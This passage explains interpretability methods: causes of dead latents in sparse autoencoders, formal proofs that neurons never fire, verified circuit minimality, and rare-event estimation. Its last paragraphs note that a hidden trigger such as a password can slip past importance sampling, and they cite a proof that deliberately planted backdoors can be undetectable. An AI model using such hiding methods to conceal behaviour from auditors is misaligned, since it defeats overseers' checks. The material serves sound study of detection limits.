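Here $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, $\gamma$ is the size of the constant part of the activity relative to the varying part, and $N$ is the number of tokens examined. For AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, $\gamma$ is about 15. The formula then gives 39% of latents as dead when $N$ is 100,000 and 34% when it is a billion, so examining more tokens shows few of the dead-looking latents to be active. If $\gamma$ is 2, the share falls from 1.7% to 0.14%, so most of the latents that looked dead were only rarely active.

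With the same settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3. Subtracting the constant part at the start reduced the share of latents that began dead on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, another protein model, an autoencoder with 2,048 latents that used this correction captured 100 known biological concepts, while an uncorrected one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

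Chaudhry and colleagues instead attribute dead latents to the penalty that keeps the number of active latents low. When latents point in similar directions, a tiny change in the input can abruptly change which ones should ideally activate, and an autoencoder's simple encoder can't learn to follow these jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unsuitable starting weights, too strong a penalty, and competition from latents that already cover the common patterns as causes. *Aligned Training* reports about 20% dead latents in standard autoencoders with 4,096 latents and almost none when training constrains the weights. These explanations are compatible, and Simon and colleagues say they didn't analyse deaths caused by the penalty during training.

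All of these causes lie in the autoencoder or in how well it suits the activity it describes, so a dead latent is not evidence that the model lacks a concept or that some part of the model is useless. The ESM3 concepts, for example, were in the model all along.

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron is dead on a set of test inputs if its sum is never positive on them. Deleting it doesn't change the network's output on any of those inputs, so the only doubt is about untested ones. GPT-2 uses a smoother function that gives small nonzero outputs for most negative sums, so calling one of its neurons dead requires a threshold, and an ablation to check that the small outputs don't matter.

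### Proving that a neuron can never fire

Sometimes a calculation can replace the sample. Suppose a ReLU neuron reads the brightness of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and its weighted sum is

$$z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 - 2.5$$

The sum is largest when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, which gives −0.5. The neuron therefore outputs zero for every allowed input, and one line of arithmetic has covered infinitely many of them. In general, if input $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, has weight $w_i$, and the neuron's bias is $b$, then

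$$z_{\max} = b+\sum_i \max(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)$$

The proof holds only for the allowed range. If a faulty camera sent a brightness of 1.3 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, the sum would be 0.1 and the neuron would fire.

For deeper layers, the limits on one layer's outputs can serve as the limits on the next layer's inputs, but they soon become too loose. Suppose a later neuron computes $a+c-1.5$, where $a=x$ and $c=1-x$ for some $x$ between 0 and 1. Both $a$ and $c$ can reach 1, so the formula gives a maximum of 0.5 and can't rule out that the neuron fires. But $a$ and $c$ can't both be 1 at once. They always add up to 1, so the neuron's sum is always −0.5. Failing to prove that a neuron never fires is therefore not evidence that it can.

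Better verifiers track such dependencies and split hard problems into cases, depending on whether each uncertain neuron is on or off. Fifty uncertain neurons could require about 10¹⁵ cases. Testing every input is also impractical for a language model, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 2.5 billion inputs of two tokens and 127 trillion of three.

### Formal guarantees for circuits

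Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to prove claims about circuits in image classifiers. Their guarantees come in two kinds, both with a fixed tolerance:

- **Input robustness.** The circuit's output stays within the tolerance of the full network's for every image in a small region around the sample images, while everything outside the circuit has a fixed value such as zero.
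- **Patching robustness.** On each sample image, the circuit's output stays within the tolerance whatever values the parts outside it take, as long as some image in the region could produce those values.

In the earlier notation for nonfunction, input robustness covers a continuous set of inputs $X$ with one replacement value, and patching robustness covers a continuous set of replacement values $V$ with a few inputs. To prove either one, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, and the verifier checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance.

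The search starts from the whole network and goes through the parts one by one, removing each part if the proof still succeeds without it. For comparison, they ran the same search with a check on sampled inputs in place of the proof, and then measured how many of the 100 resulting circuits were robust over the whole region:

| Images | Robust when chosen by sampling | Average parts kept, sampling / proof | Average time, sampling / proof |
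|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

All the circuits found by proof were robust, and on average they needed only one to three more parts than those found by sampling. Most of the circuits found by sampling were therefore missing a part that mattered on a nearby image. In the tests of patching robustness, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation and 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation passed over the whole range of replacement values.

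Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of a minimal circuit. They illustrate these with a toy network of six parts that combines its parts' outputs by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Part A outputs $x_2$, parts B and C both output $x_1$, parts D and E both output $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and part F always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network's output is always $x_2$:

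| Kind of minimal circuit | What it guarantees, besides matching the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the match | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | A, B and C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | B and D |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | A |

The circuit of A, B and C doesn't need B and C, which cancel and can be removed together. The circuit of B and D matches the network on every input and needs both of its parts, but it leaves out A, which computes the answer alone. A proof that a circuit is sufficient and minimal therefore shows that the network's output can be reproduced without the other parts, but not that those parts do nothing.

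Removing parts one at a time doesn't always produce a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that it does if putting parts back can never break the match. They also prove that this condition holds when a circuit must pass both robustness tests at once, provided the range of replacement values is broad enough and allows any mixture of them. Requiring a circuit to pass both tests resembles adversarial ablation, but with a proof instead of a search for the worst case.

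The networks are small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. The largest circuits contain about 66 filters, which are detectors that a network slides across an image, while GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Their proofs cover only images very close to the samples, so they give no guarantee for a new photograph.

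### Estimating events too rare to sample

When a proof is out of reach and an event is too rare to appear in a sample, researchers can try to estimate its probability indirectly. One method is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ that makes the event common and then corrects for the distortion:

$$P(\text{event})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{event on }x]\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

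Here $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in ordinary use, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron fires only when two particular words appear side by side, and each word independently has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The true rate is 1 in 10 billion, so ordinary sampling would need about 10 billion pairs to find one. If the researcher instead draws each word with a probability of 1 in 10, the neuron fires on 1 pair in 100. Each firing then gets a weight of (0.00001/0.1)², or one hundred-millionth. A thousand samples would give about ten firings and an estimate close to the true rate.

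The difficulty is choosing $Q$. In this example, the researcher already knew which words to draw more often. If the neuron also responds to a password that $Q$ almost never produces, the estimate will be too low, and the error will not be visible in the result. Gradients can help by showing which changes to an input would bring the neuron closer to firing, but they can miss a trigger if having only part of it brings the neuron no closer.

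Another method is to extrapolate from how close a neuron came to activating. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum looks normally distributed over 100,000 tokens, with an average of −6 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum never comes near zero in the sample, but the fitted curve puts the chance of a positive value at about 1 in a billion. This method uses more information than the rule of three, which could only limit the rate to 30 in a million.

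The extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve far beyond the data. If one token in 100,000 came from a group with the same average but a standard deviation of 2, the true rate would be about 15 times higher, and the sample would contain only about one of those tokens. The formula that Simon and colleagues use for dead latents also assumes a normal distribution. On some layers it predicted too many dead latents, because unusual tokens produced more extreme values than a normal distribution would and activated latents it had counted as dead.

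Estimation is harder still if someone has hidden the trigger on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find some kinds of deliberately hidden behaviour. They considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a model, and their result doesn't imply that ordinary training hides behaviour in this way.
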